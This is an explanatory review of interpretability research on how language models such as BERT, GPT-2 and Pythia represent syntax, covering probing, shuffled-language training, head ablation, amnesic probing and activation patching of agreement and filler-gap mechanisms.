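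In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) used sentences like this to find where word order overrides word meaning in an ordinary model. For each layer of BERT and GPT-2, they trained a probe (a small neural network) to tell subjects from objects, using 864 subject nouns and 864 object nouns from normal sentences. They then separated typical nouns, whose role the probe could already guess from the word's context-free vector, from atypical ones, such as inanimate subjects.

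For typical nouns, the probe's accuracy was high in every layer. For atypical nouns, the probe was wrong in the lowest layers, improved gradually through the first half of BERT, and became accurate only after the middle layers. Most nouns in ordinary text are typical, so averaging over all nouns makes it look as if even the lowest layers distinguish subjects from objects.

A probe could still infer an atypical noun's role from the other words in the sentence. To rule this out, the researchers swapped the subject and object in real sentences and tested the same probes on both versions. In the higher layers, the probes usually identified "onion" as the object in the original and the subject in the swapped version. Because both versions contain the same words, only word order can account for the difference.

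The probes might have learned only that subjects come early. To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained and tested probes on sentences with words moved by at most two places, which preserves whether a noun comes early or late. Accuracy on atypical nouns dropped to near chance. Rough position is therefore not enough, but the probes could still have used the more specific rule that the noun just before the verb is the subject. The shuffling often breaks that pattern, while swapping subject and object leaves it intact. A phrase like "the onion that the chef chopped", where both nouns come before the verb, would be a better test.

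The results for GPT-2 were similar but need a different explanation. When GPT-2 processes "onion" in "The onion chopped the chef", the causal mask prevents it from attending to "chopped". Any information the probe finds at that noun must therefore come from the noun and the words before it, perhaps from the fact that no verb has appeared yet.

### Unnatural word orders in left-to-right models

For a model that predicts the next word, shuffling also makes the training task harder. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) used this difficulty to test a claim by Noam Chomsky and others that language models learn real languages no more easily than ones no human could acquire. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, some on about 100 million words of English and others on altered versions of the same text, with five training runs for each version.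 They then compared how well each model predicted new sentences from its own language.

Some versions shuffle the tokens of each sentence. The shuffle can be random or follow a fixed rule, such as one rearrangement for all nine-token sentences and another for all ten-token sentences. Local versions shuffle only within windows of three, five or ten tokens. Other versions reverse the sentence or part of it. In a third group, the verb loses its ending and a separate marker for singular or plural appears four words or four tokens later, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf **s**".

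Normal English had lower perplexity throughout training than any of its shuffled versions. Random shuffles were hardest to predict, followed by fixed rearrangements of whole sentences and then local shuffles, which were easier with smaller windows. Reversing sentences or moving markers made much less difference. This ranking doesn't directly measure syntax. Kallini and colleagues suspect it arises because models more easily learn languages in which words that help predict each other are close together.

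Probes trained to label stretches of text as noun phrases, verb phrases and so on did about as well on models trained on reversed sentences or displaced markers as on the control models. But both kinds of altered language keep the words of most phrases together, and the researchers didn't run this test on the shuffled languages.

They also used activation patching to see how the models chose between the singular and plural markers. They copied activations from a run with a plural subject into a run with a singular one, one layer and token at a time. Up to about layer 3, copying activations at the subject's position changed the model's choice of marker. In later layers, copying them at the last token before the marker did. This pattern was the same whether the marker stood next to the verb or four words away, but the model with the adjacent marker developed it sooner. All the test sentences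 for a given language had their subject in the same place, so the result doesn't show whether the models tracked the subject or the noun at that position.

### What makes a language impossible?

Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, argues that the comparison with displaced markers tests the wrong contrast. Human languages often have rules linking distant words, but these rules depend on phrases, never on a count of words. The control language puts the marker right after the verb, so it involves no distance. The experiment therefore compares counting with adjacency and leaves open whether counting rules are harder for GPT-2 to learn than phrase-based ones.

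Hunter proposes a control that puts the marker after the verb's object:

| Rule | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Four words after the verb | He clean the bookshelf with glee **s** | He clean it with a big **s** red broom |
| After the object | He clean the bookshelf **s** with glee | He clean it **s** with a big red broom |

In both languages the marker can be some distance from the verb, but only the second rule depends on phrases. Hunter acknowledges that such a corpus would be hard to build automatically, because researchers would have to decide which phrase is the object in every sentence.

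Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object to the shuffled languages because a random shuffle has no order to learn. They also argue that using a different rearrangement for each sentence length requires the model to learn many arbitrary languages at once, which should be hard for any learner. They give more weight to the finding that models learn reversed sentences almost as easily as English. Their criticism of the conclusion about human learning is fair, but the shuffles are still useful for studying how models depend on word order.

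The results also vary between studies. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) reproduced Kallini and colleagues' ranking for English and extended the test to 12 languages. In 11 of them, the natural version had a lower average perplexity than every shuffled or reversed version at every stage of training. In the twelfth, Italian, swapping each pair of neighboring tokens made no significant difference. But some natural languages were harder than some unnatural ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexities than English with its tokens shuffled in windows of three.

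Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found that GPT-2 did not consistently learn natural languages more easily than altered ones. They trained it on nine languages and six altered versions of each, and the natural version was easier in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. It was easier than a version with neighboring words swapped in eight of the nine languages, but easier than a fully reversed version in only two. These counts ignore the size of each difference, and many of the learning curves nearly coincided.

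Ziv and colleagues suggest that technical choices might explain the conflict. For example, they treated whole words as tokens and didn't raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training. But they argue that a real preference for natural languages shouldn't depend on such details. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, read most studies of this kind, including that of Yang and colleagues, as evidence that models learn possible languages more efficiently than impossible ones. They find the results of an earlier paper by Ziv and co-authors more mixed. They adopt Hunter's proposal as a test for future models and suggest limiting the models' memory for long stretches of text, which might bring their preferences closer to those of humans. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is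 BBS!*, likewise see testing which languages models learn well as a way to study the models' built-in biases.

### Larger models and other languages

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on the same kinds of languages. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on these languages than on the corresponding natural text.

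| Change to the sentence | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every other token first, then the rest | +30% | +15% | +13% | +10% |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | +58% | +37% | +22% | +17% |
| Random shuffle | +84% | +92% | +34% | +39% |

As models get larger, the gap shrinks for shuffles that follow a rule and grows for random ones. Larger models can probably learn the rule better, but they lose more from random shuffling because they make better use of normal word order.

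Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the larger models, which had already learned from ordinary text, so their experiment measures how well a model adapts to a new word order. It doesn't establish their conclusion that large models rely less on grammar and more on meaning. Fine-tuning also taught Sinha and colleagues' models much of the word order they had missed. Even among the Qwen models, the gap for fixed shuffles stayed at about 22% from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and fell only at 14 billion.

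Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, returned to small models trained from scratch, but with finer control over the shuffling. They used speeches from the European Parliament in ten languages and shuffled whole words, with one fixed rearrangement for each sentence length. They drew each rearrangement π with probability

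$$P(\pi)=\frac{e^{-\theta\,d(\pi)}}{Z},$$

where *d* is the number of swaps between neighbors needed to restore the original order and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. With θ = 1, "The cat sleeps" keeps its order with a probability of 0.49 and becomes "sleeps cat The" with a probability of 0.02. At θ = 0, all six orders are equally likely, and at θ = −1 the first two probabilities trade places.

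In all ten languages, the text was hardest to predict when θ was near 0. This makes it unlikely that Ziv and colleagues found no consistent effect merely because they shuffled whole words. But part of the difficulty may have little to do with grammar, because the rearrangement depends on the length of the sentence, which isn't available to a left-to-right model until the sentence ends.

Reversing sentences did little harm, as in most of the earlier studies. Reversal breaks many of a language's rules but keeps every pair of words the same distance apart, so it should do little harm if learning depends mainly on related words being close together. This result supports Kallini and colleagues' suspicion that their ranking reflects how close related words are rather than a preference for natural grammar.

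Mayer Martins and colleagues found no significant difference in tolerance of shuffling between the five languages usually classed as having free word order and the five classed as fixed (*p* = 0.55). Free-order languages might be expected to tolerate it better. Czech, for example, marks the object with an ending, so "Robot maluje kočku" ("The robot paints the cat") means the same in any order. Vocabulary statistics were much better predictors, including how much of the text the 100 most common words cover and how many pieces the tokenizer splits each word into. A regression trained on these statistics for nine languages predicted how hard the tenth would be at each level of shuffling, with an overall *R*² of 0.97. Much of that fit reflects a rise and fall in difficulty that all ten languages share. At any single level of shuffling, the statistics explained between 66% and 86% of the differences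 between languages.

Shuffling tokens (the pieces that words are split into) instead of whole words raised perplexity in every language, and raised it much more in languages such as Finnish and Czech, whose words tend to have more pieces. In those languages, shuffling tokens scrambles the insides of words as well as their order, so a high perplexity can't be attributed to word order alone.

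## What happens when syntactic heads or directions are removed?

Ablation removes certain heads or directions from an ordinary trained model. It is a more targeted test than shuffling the training text, which affects everything the model learns. If heads that match the syntax tree help a model choose "sleeps" over "sleep", removing them should make it choose the wrong form more often.

### Four ways to ablate a head

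*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) compared three ways to replace a head's output. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a batch of text. Resample ablation uses the head's output on unrelated text, so later layers receive a realistic vector with the wrong content.

Zeroing has an awkward side effect. Before a transformer turns the residual stream into predictions, it divides the vector by a scale factor *S* that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller factor, *S′*, and everything else in the vector counts for more. If *z* is a token's score before the softmax and Δ is the change in the head's own contribution to that score, then

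$$\text{change in score}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)z+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta .$$

Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, of which the head contributed 0.2, and *S* is 2% larger than *S′*. Removing the head then changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.2, or about +0.1. The correct token becomes more likely, even though the head had been raising its score. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases when they zeroed a head in the last layer of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

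The fourth method, flattening, lets the head keep copying but stops it from selecting which tokens to copy from. Sashida and colleagues keep the weight on the first token, which heads in left-to-right models tend to attend to by default, and spread the remaining weight evenly over the other available tokens. Suppose that at "dogs" in "The cat near the dogs sleeps", a head gives 0.60 to the first token, 0.31 to "cat" and 0.03 to each of the other three. After flattening, the first token still gets 0.60, but "cat" and the other three get 0.10 each.

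All four methods can harm a model for reasons unrelated to syntax, because later layers have adapted to the head's usual output. Researchers therefore also ablate the same number of randomly chosen heads. Only damage beyond what this control causes counts as evidence about the selected heads.

### Flattening the heads that match syntax

In their main experiment, Sashida and colleagues took the 10% of heads that best matched one link, from "sat" to "chair" in "He sat on the chair", and the 10% that best matched the two-link path from "sat" to "on". They tested the flattened models on BLiMP's minimal pairs and on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage and requires information from the wider context. For GPT-2 XL, accuracy fell by this many percentage points:

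| Heads flattened | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for the one-link relation | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Top 10% for the two-link path | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both sets together | 7.11 | 32.99 |

Each of the first two sets contains 120 of the model's 1,200 heads. Removing either set, or the combined set, did more damage than removing random sets of the same size. Removing the combined set should do more damage than removing either of the first two, whatever its heads do, because it is larger.

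The researchers report results for the other two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, only in charts. In both, removing the selected heads also generally did more damage than removing random ones, and removing the two-link heads did more damage than removing the one-link heads. The difference between selected and random heads was smaller for Llama 3 on LAMBADA. The researchers repeated the experiment with eight other pairs of relations and found the same pattern in seven. In the eighth, which covers loosely joined clauses such as "Just go here, it's simply amazing", removing the selected heads did about as much damage as removing random ones.

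### A grammatical role or a general one?

Flattening both sets lowered GPT-2 XL's accuracy far more on LAMBADA than on BLiMP, although BLiMP is the grammar test. The two drops aren't directly comparable. Random guessing scores 50% on BLiMP but close to zero on LAMBADA, so accuracy has further to fall on LAMBADA. The two sentences in each BLiMP minimal pair also share most of their words, so damage that makes both less probable by the same factor doesn't change which is more probable.

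Still, this pattern is poor evidence for a specifically grammatical role. Flattening the heads badly damaged general word prediction, whereas if they handled only prepositional phrases, it should mainly affect sentences whose grammar depends on such phrases. When Sashida and colleagues plotted BLiMP's sets separately, flattening the two-link heads did slightly more harm than flattening the one-link heads in many of them, even though these sets mostly test other constructions.

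Word distance might explain the difference between the two kinds of head. Word pairs on the two-link path are adjacent much more often than pairs in the one-link relation, so the two-link selection probably includes more heads that simply attend to nearby words. Flattening those heads would harm almost any prediction.

The random control is also weaker than it looks. Flattening preserves the weight on the first token, so it barely changes a head that puts 0.95 of its weight there. A random set may contain many such heads, while a head that matches a relation well must often put its largest weight on another token. In GPT-2 XL and Qwen3, the selected heads also tended to be in the earlier layers, where damage can affect more of the later computation. A stricter control would use heads from the same layers whose attention is equally concentrated but doesn't follow a grammatical relation.

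### When other components take over

An ablation can also make a head look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of factual recall, found that removing one attention layer made another layer compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training and might have explained the compensation.

Rushing and Nanda measured the same effect for single heads. They first calculated a head's direct effect, which is how much its output by itself raises the score of the correct next token. Then they replaced that output and ran the rest of the model. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

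In Pythia 1B, tested on a million tokens of ordinary text, this self-repair affected many heads. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes more than made up for the loss. Perhaps 30% of it came from the change of scale described above, and some came from feed-forward neurons that normally cancel part of the output of earlier components.

Backup can therefore hide a head's grammatical role. Suppose two heads both carry the number of "cat" to "dogs", the position where the model chooses the verb. Removing either head might change nothing, while removing both could leave the model with only the plural "dogs" to base the verb on. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which studies ambiguous words rather than syntax, reports a case like this in a Pythia model. Early in training, removing two heads together did much more damage than removing either alone. By the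 end of training, removing one of them was nearly as harmful as removing both. Ablating large sets of heads, as Sashida and colleagues did, reduces the risk of missing such roles but makes it harder to tell what any one head contributes.

### Heads compared with feed-forward networks

Backup also complicates comparisons between attention and the rest of the model. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied sentence transformations such as changing "The teacher graded the exams" to "The exams were graded by the teacher". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on such pairs. In ablation tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, they zeroed one head or one feed-forward block at a time and measured the drop in the probability of a token indicating the correct transformation.

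Feed-forward blocks accounted for 65% of the total effect across all layers, and attention heads for 35%. Several heads contributed to each transformation, and none was a bottleneck. The last third of the network accounted for 38% of the effect, only slightly more than an equal share. But when the researchers decoded the residual stream after each layer, the probability of the correct token was near zero before layer 20 and rose sharply in the last third.

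These percentages don't mean that feed-forward networks do two thirds of the syntactic processing. If two heads can replace each other, zeroing either one alone has little effect, so the total leaves out their joint contribution. A feed-forward block is also much larger than a single head, so zeroing it disturbs the model more. And a feed-forward network needs information that heads have copied from other positions to bring "exams" to the front of the sentence.

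The task also requires more than syntax. The fine-tuning prompts name each transformation by a letter, as in "Transform (A)", so part of the measured effect may come from recalling what the letter stands for. Another part may come from choosing the right verb form. The result is better evidence that many components share the work than that the work is divided in any particular way between the two types.

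### Damage that is not evidence of use

Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. Chen and colleagues note that a network may fail after an intervention because it handles unfamiliar internal states poorly, even if it doesn't rely on the removed structure. They also suggest that a behavior might develop early in training and later stop being useful, yet remain entangled with the rest of the network.

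An early head might write 2 units along some direction that a later component cancels by writing −2. If researchers zero the head and the later component doesn't adjust, the −2 remains in the residual stream and may make the prediction worse. Comparing the result with ablations of random heads doesn't fully control for this, because random heads may interact less with other components. Resample ablation reduces the problem by replacing the head's output with a realistic one from another sentence, but this can still create a combination of activations the model has never encountered.

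Strengthening a head is a useful cross-check on removing one, because an arbitrary change is less likely to improve a model than to harm it. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) found that amplifying three heads in Pythia 1B improved or maintained accuracy on BLiMP's questions and related constructions.

### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

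Another way to avoid imposing an unfamiliar change on a finished model is to intervene during training, so that the model can adapt. Chen and colleagues penalized BERT for attention between grammatically linked words, which kept its heads from matching syntax trees. The table compares the penalized model with the others they trained. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks. Each pair of numbers is the result after 100,000 and 300,000 training steps, averaged over three runs.

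| Attention between linked words | Prediction loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 / 1.55 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.75 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 / 1.76 | 0.69 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.62 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 / 2.17 | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.74 / 0.77 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 / 1.55 | 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.76 |

The penalized model is worse at predicting text in general, but this may not fully explain its low grammar scores. After 300,000 steps, it predicts text about as well as the normal model did after 100,000, with a loss of 1.76 against 1.77. Their GLUE scores are also almost equal, but the penalized model scores 12 points lower on BLiMP. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because each model was run only three times and the gap is a little over twice its standard error.

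The rewarded model, by contrast, predicts text much worse than the normal model and does poorly on GLUE, but its BLiMP scores are no lower. So this intervention affects grammar and general ability differently, unlike the flattening experiment, which greatly worsened general word prediction.

The researchers found further evidence by varying when they lifted the penalty. This let them delay the point at which heads began to match syntax trees, and the jump in BLiMP scores consistently came after that point. If they lifted the penalty too late, the heads never began to match syntax trees as sharply as they usually do. The slight advantage from a brief early penalty was no longer significant by 300,000 steps.

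These results support the view that syntactic attention helps BERT acquire grammar. But many linked words are neighbors, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words. In the penalized model, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention, and the researchers think it relied more on distant words and their meanings. Penalizing attention between unlinked words at the same distances would help show whether grammar scores fell because the model lost syntactic links or local attention. Even the fully penalized model scored above the 50% expected from guessing, so it could get some of the pairs right without heads that match the tree.

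### How to erase a direction

If grammatical information lies along directions in the residual stream, researchers can remove it there, regardless of which heads or other components wrote it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to find such directions, erased them from BERT's vectors, and checked whether the model still predicted words correctly.

To erase a direction *w* from a vector *h*, one subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *w*:

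$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w.$$

Suppose four words have these two-dimensional vectors, and a probe has found that the direction *w* = (1, −1) separates singular from plural:

| Word | Original vector | After erasing (1, −1) | After erasing (1, 1) instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) |
| cats | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| fox | (5, 3) | (4, 4) | (1, −1) |
| foxes | (3, 5) | (4, 4) | (−1, 1) |

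Erasing (1, −1) makes "cat" and "cats" identical but keeps cats distinct from foxes. Erasing (1, 1) preserves number but makes the animals indistinguishable. Either erasure removes information a model might need, so a fall in accuracy means little unless it exceeds the fall from erasing random directions.

Real vectors usually encode a property along many directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection, which trains a probe, erases the directions it relies on, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until a probe does little better than always guessing the most common label. They added a second control, which gives the model the correct labels back and retrains its output layer. If the model's accuracy doesn't recover, the erasure has removed more than label information.

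### What erasing grammar did to word prediction

Elazar and colleagues applied this method to dependency labels, which name a word's relation to its governor, such as subject or determiner. The smaller BERT model predicted 56.98% of masked words correctly before erasure and 4.67% afterward. But erasing the same number of random directions also gave 4.67%. Each erasure removed up to 820 directions, more than the vectors' 768 dimensions, and left no usable information. Restoring the correct labels raised accuracy to only 20.46%. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether BERT uses dependency labels to predict masked words.

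Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test with gentler methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Mean projection computes the average vector for each label and erases the direction between that average and the average for all other words, which removes one direction per label, or 41 in all. LEACE also removed 41 directions, and is mathematically guaranteed to remove all linear information about the labels from the data used to fit it.

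| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy without dependency labels (%) | Accuracy without as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection, original | 820 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Iterative projection, repeated | 738 | 16.96 | 9.24 |
| Mean projection | 41 | 44.61 | 56.70 |
| LEACE | 41 | 48.20 | 56.54 |

With the gentler methods, erasing dependency labels lowers accuracy by about 9 to 12 points, while erasing random directions lowers it by less than half a point. BERT's word predictions therefore depend on directions that carry these labels. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the correct labels after either method, accuracy rose above its original level. This is consistent with accuracy having fallen mainly because the labels were lost, though correct labels also give the model extra help.

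However, dependency labels overlap heavily with word classes. For example, a word in the determiner relation is nearly always a determiner such as "the". Erasing 45 fine-grained word classes by mean projection cut accuracy further, to 34.20%. In the original study, erasing 12 broad classes cut accuracy on masked determiners from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on masked nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT may mainly use these directions to tell what kind of word belongs in the masked position. None of these tests shows that it uses the links in the dependency tree to find, say, the subject of a verb.

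Some grammatical information was easy to detect but hardly mattered for prediction. Probes detected the beginnings and ends of phrases with 83% to 86% accuracy on masked words, yet erasing either kind of boundary from the final layer lowered prediction accuracy by less than 2 points. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT has already used this information before the final layer. Erasing phrase boundaries from the middle layers affected prediction more, although the effect was still small for phrase beginnings.

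Later layers can also rebuild erased information, because linear erasure leaves nonlinear traces and other words' vectors may still contain clues. When the word itself was visible, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal after the researchers erased its broad class from one of the first seven layers. When the word was masked, later layers recovered much less after early erasure. Probes on those layers identified the class only 33% to 42% of the time after it was erased from the second layer.

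## Which attention heads carry grammatical information to the word that needs it?

Ablation can show that a model needs a head, but not what information the head carries. Activation patching can narrow this down by replacing the head's output with the output the same head produced for a slightly different sentence. If the two sentences differ only in the number of the subject, and the patch changes the verb the model predicts, the head's output must carry something that depends on the subject's number.

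### Patching one head, step by step

Suppose the base prompt is "The cat near the dogs" and the patch prompt is "The cats near the dogs". In both, a left-to-right model chooses the verb at the last token, "dogs". Testing one head takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the patch prompt and save the head's output at "dogs".
2. Run it on the base prompt and record the probabilities of "sleeps" and "sleep".
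3. Run the base prompt again, but replace the head's output at "dogs" with the saved one. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record the two probabilities again.

Patching can test whether a head carries information about the subject to the word before the verb. Take the prompts "The cat near the dogs" and "The cats near the dogs". Researchers run the model on the first prompt, but replace one head's output at "dogs" with its output from the second. If this makes "sleep" more likely relative to "sleeps", the head's output at "dogs" carries information about the subject. A head that copies only the number of "dogs" gives much the same output in both prompts, so patching it changes little. Researchers repeat the test for every head and average the results over many pairs of prompts.

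Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, measured the effect of a patch with a log-odds ratio. For this pair of prompts it is

$$\ln\left(\frac{p(\text{sleeps})}{p(\text{sleep})}\cdot\frac{p^{*}(\text{sleep})}{p^{*}(\text{sleeps})}\right),$$

where *p* is a probability on the base prompt before the patch and *p\** is the same probability after it. To take invented numbers, suppose the model gives "sleeps" 0.08 and "sleep" 0.02 before the patch, and 0.03 and 0.06 after it. The odds were 4 to 1 for "sleeps" and are now 2 to 1 for "sleep", so the effect is ln(4 × 2), or about 2.1. Another head might only reduce the odds from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1. Its effect would be ln 2, or about 0.7, and the model would still choose "sleeps". A positive effect therefore doesn't mean that the patch changed the model's choice.

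The same procedure works for a feed-forward network's output or for the entire residual stream at one token. Patching the residual stream shows where in the sentence the information is after each layer, and patching heads shows which heads moved it there.

### Near and distant subjects

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, used this approach to study agreement, mainly in five sizes of GPT-2. They first measured how much changing the subject's number affects the model's preference between verb forms without any patch. If a model favors the correct verb by 40 to 1 after the singular subject and by 50 to 1 after the plural one (invented numbers again), the total effect is 40 × 50 − 1 = 1,999.

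When the verb came right after the subject, GPT-2's total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000. Adverbs between the subject and verb made the effects larger, as in "The father openly and deliberately avoids". A phrase with another noun made them smaller, as in "The mother behind the cars approves". Both examples have three words between subject and verb, so distance alone can't explain the difference.

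Finlayson and colleagues then patched individual neurons (single numbers in a layer's vectors) and averaged the effects of the strongest 5% in each layer. When subject and verb were adjacent, the effects grew steadily toward the last layer. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper middle of the model, then fell to zero at the top. The researchers conclude that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one of which works only for adjacent words.

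The architecture may explain part of this difference. After "The cat", the model predicts the verb from the vector for "cat", so the number information can stay there. After "The cat near the dogs", it predicts the verb from the vector for "dogs", so heads have to copy the number information there before the last layers. After that, the vector for "cat" can no longer affect the verb. XLNet, which trains on many permutations of each sentence, showed only the second pattern, even for adjacent subjects. Finlayson and colleagues suspect that the varied orders kept it from developing a separate mechanism for adjacent subjects.

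The researchers had less success with heads. In GPT-2 Small, the positive and negative effects of patching single heads nearly canceled out, and they say these effects may be noise. Zeroing heads gave more consistent results, and one head in the first layer always had a strong effect. But that head always attends to the second word of the prompt, and another head in the third layer always attends to the fifth. In "The cat near the dogs", those words are the subject and the attractor. In any set of sentences that begin this way, a head that always attends to the second word would appear to find the subject.

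### Three heads that link a question word to its gap

Stronger evidence for particular heads comes from a different kind of grammatical link. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so the usual object position after the verb is empty. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty position the gap. A model has to keep track of the filler until it reaches the gap to avoid adding a second object, as in the ungrammatical "The man knows who the teacher liked her".

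*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* reports patching experiments on seven constructions of this kind, mainly in Pythia 1B, a model with 16 layers:

| Construction | Prompt that needs a gap | Prompt that needs an object |
|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | The man knows who the teacher liked | The man knows that the teacher liked |
| Question after "wonder" | The boy wondered who the doctor admired | The boy wondered if the doctor admired |
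| Main-clause question | Then, who did the girl choose | Then, did the girl choose |
| Relative clause | The customer who the lady sounded like | The customer and the lady sounded like |
| Cleft | It was the man that the boss scared | It was clear that the boss scared |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the dancer is listening to | That the dancer is listening to |
| Topicalization | Actually, the kid the guest hated | Actually, the guest hated |

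After a prompt in the middle column, the next token should leave the gap open, as a period or question mark often does. After a prompt in the last column, it should be an object such as "her".

Only a few heads had a clear effect at the last word, and heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 stood out across the constructions. (Head 7.5 is head 5 in layer 7, counting from zero.) The effect of patching the residual stream at the last word also rose sharply around layer 7. The researchers infer that early feed-forward networks encode the filler's role at the filler itself, the heads then copy this information to the last word, and later feed-forward networks turn it into a prediction. They found the same three heads when they used 20 sentences from real text.

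To test whether these heads simply carry any important information across a few words, the researchers used control pairs such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", where the model also needs a word from several positions back. The effects were distributed differently across the model's components, so distance alone doesn't determine which heads matter. But the control differs from the gap sentences in many other ways, including that it requires factual knowledge.

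The researchers also patched versions of the model saved earlier in training. The effects in the residual stream had nearly reached their final level by step 4,000 of 143,000 for questions after "know", but were still below it at step 10,000 for pseudo-clefts. Embedded questions, which follow verbs such as "know" and "wonder", are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts in a sample of English web text, and this difference probably explains the delay. The model ended up using the same mechanism for both constructions.

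Larger models also had a shared mechanism. The researchers tested Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion. The models with more layers moved the information in earlier layers. The two Pythia models, with the same number of layers but different widths, gave similar results.

### Are these heads specific to gaps?

The researchers found these heads using sentences with missing objects, but multiplying the heads' outputs by up to 1.5 also improved Pythia 1B's BLiMP scores for missing subjects and gaps after prepositions. Most scores that had room to improve rose steadily as the multiplier increased from 0.8 to 1.5.

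Subject-verb agreement improved as well, but only in sentences with a distractor in a prepositional phrase or relative clause between subject and verb, such as "The cat near the dogs sleeps". Scores also rose noticeably for several other kinds of sentence, including those that test reflexive pronouns, nested clauses, quantifiers and words such as "any". The name "filler-gap heads" may therefore be too narrow. The researchers suggest that the heads track hierarchical structure more generally, but the result also fits heads that carry many kinds of grammatical information over a distance.

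Amplifying the heads that matter for gaps also helped slightly on a different task, HANS, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another when the words they share are misleading. The accuracy of an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B rose from 52.3% to 54.9%.

### No shared heads for "any" and "ever"

The words "any" and "ever" are usually acceptable only in certain contexts, such as negation, questions, conditionals, superlatives and phrases with "only". For example, "No student has liked any" can begin a grammatical sentence, but "The student has liked any" sounds wrong. The same study tested eight such contexts in Pythia 1B.

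This required a change to the log-odds measure. "Some" is often acceptable whether or not "any" is, so comparing their probabilities within one prompt reveals little about licensing. The researchers instead compared the probability of "any" or "ever" in the prompt that licenses it with its probability in the prompt that doesn't, before and after the patch.

The researchers found no mechanism common to all eight contexts. After "no", information reached the last word in earlier layers than in other contexts. For conditionals and superlatives, different heads and feed-forward networks had the largest effects. They think this is because licensing depends on meaning as well as syntax, and each context combines the two differently.

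That is plausible, but the prompts also vary more than the filler-gap prompts do. One pair contrasts "fastest" with "fast", another contrasts "if" with "while", and another contrasts a question with a statement. A model might use different heads to detect each contrast and still combine the results in a way that patching one component at a time doesn't reveal.

### From the subject to the last word

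Information also moves to the last word in larger models. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) gave OLMo-2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, prompts that turn an active sentence into a passive one. One patch prompt was "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which should continue with "linguist". The base prompt had "actor" in place of "linguist".

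In one experiment, researchers patched the residual stream at one token and one layer at a time. The patch was effective at the subject of the first sentence in early layers and at the last token in late layers. Attention heads must have carried the information from the subject to the last token, but the experiment doesn't identify which ones.

The task doesn't require a model to understand the passive, either. Each prompt mentions two people and repeats one, so a model could answer correctly by naming the other. A prompt such as "the linguist will see the student. the linguist will be seen by the" would remove this shortcut, although its second sentence wouldn't follow from the first.

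Zhang and McCoy also tried to predict the effects of patching from a formula. It treats a sentence's vector as a sum of words in grammatical roles:

$$h\approx W\big(f_{\text{linguist}}\otimes r_{\text{subject}}+f_{\text{see}}\otimes r_{\text{verb}}+f_{\text{student}}\otimes r_{\text{object}}\big)+b$$

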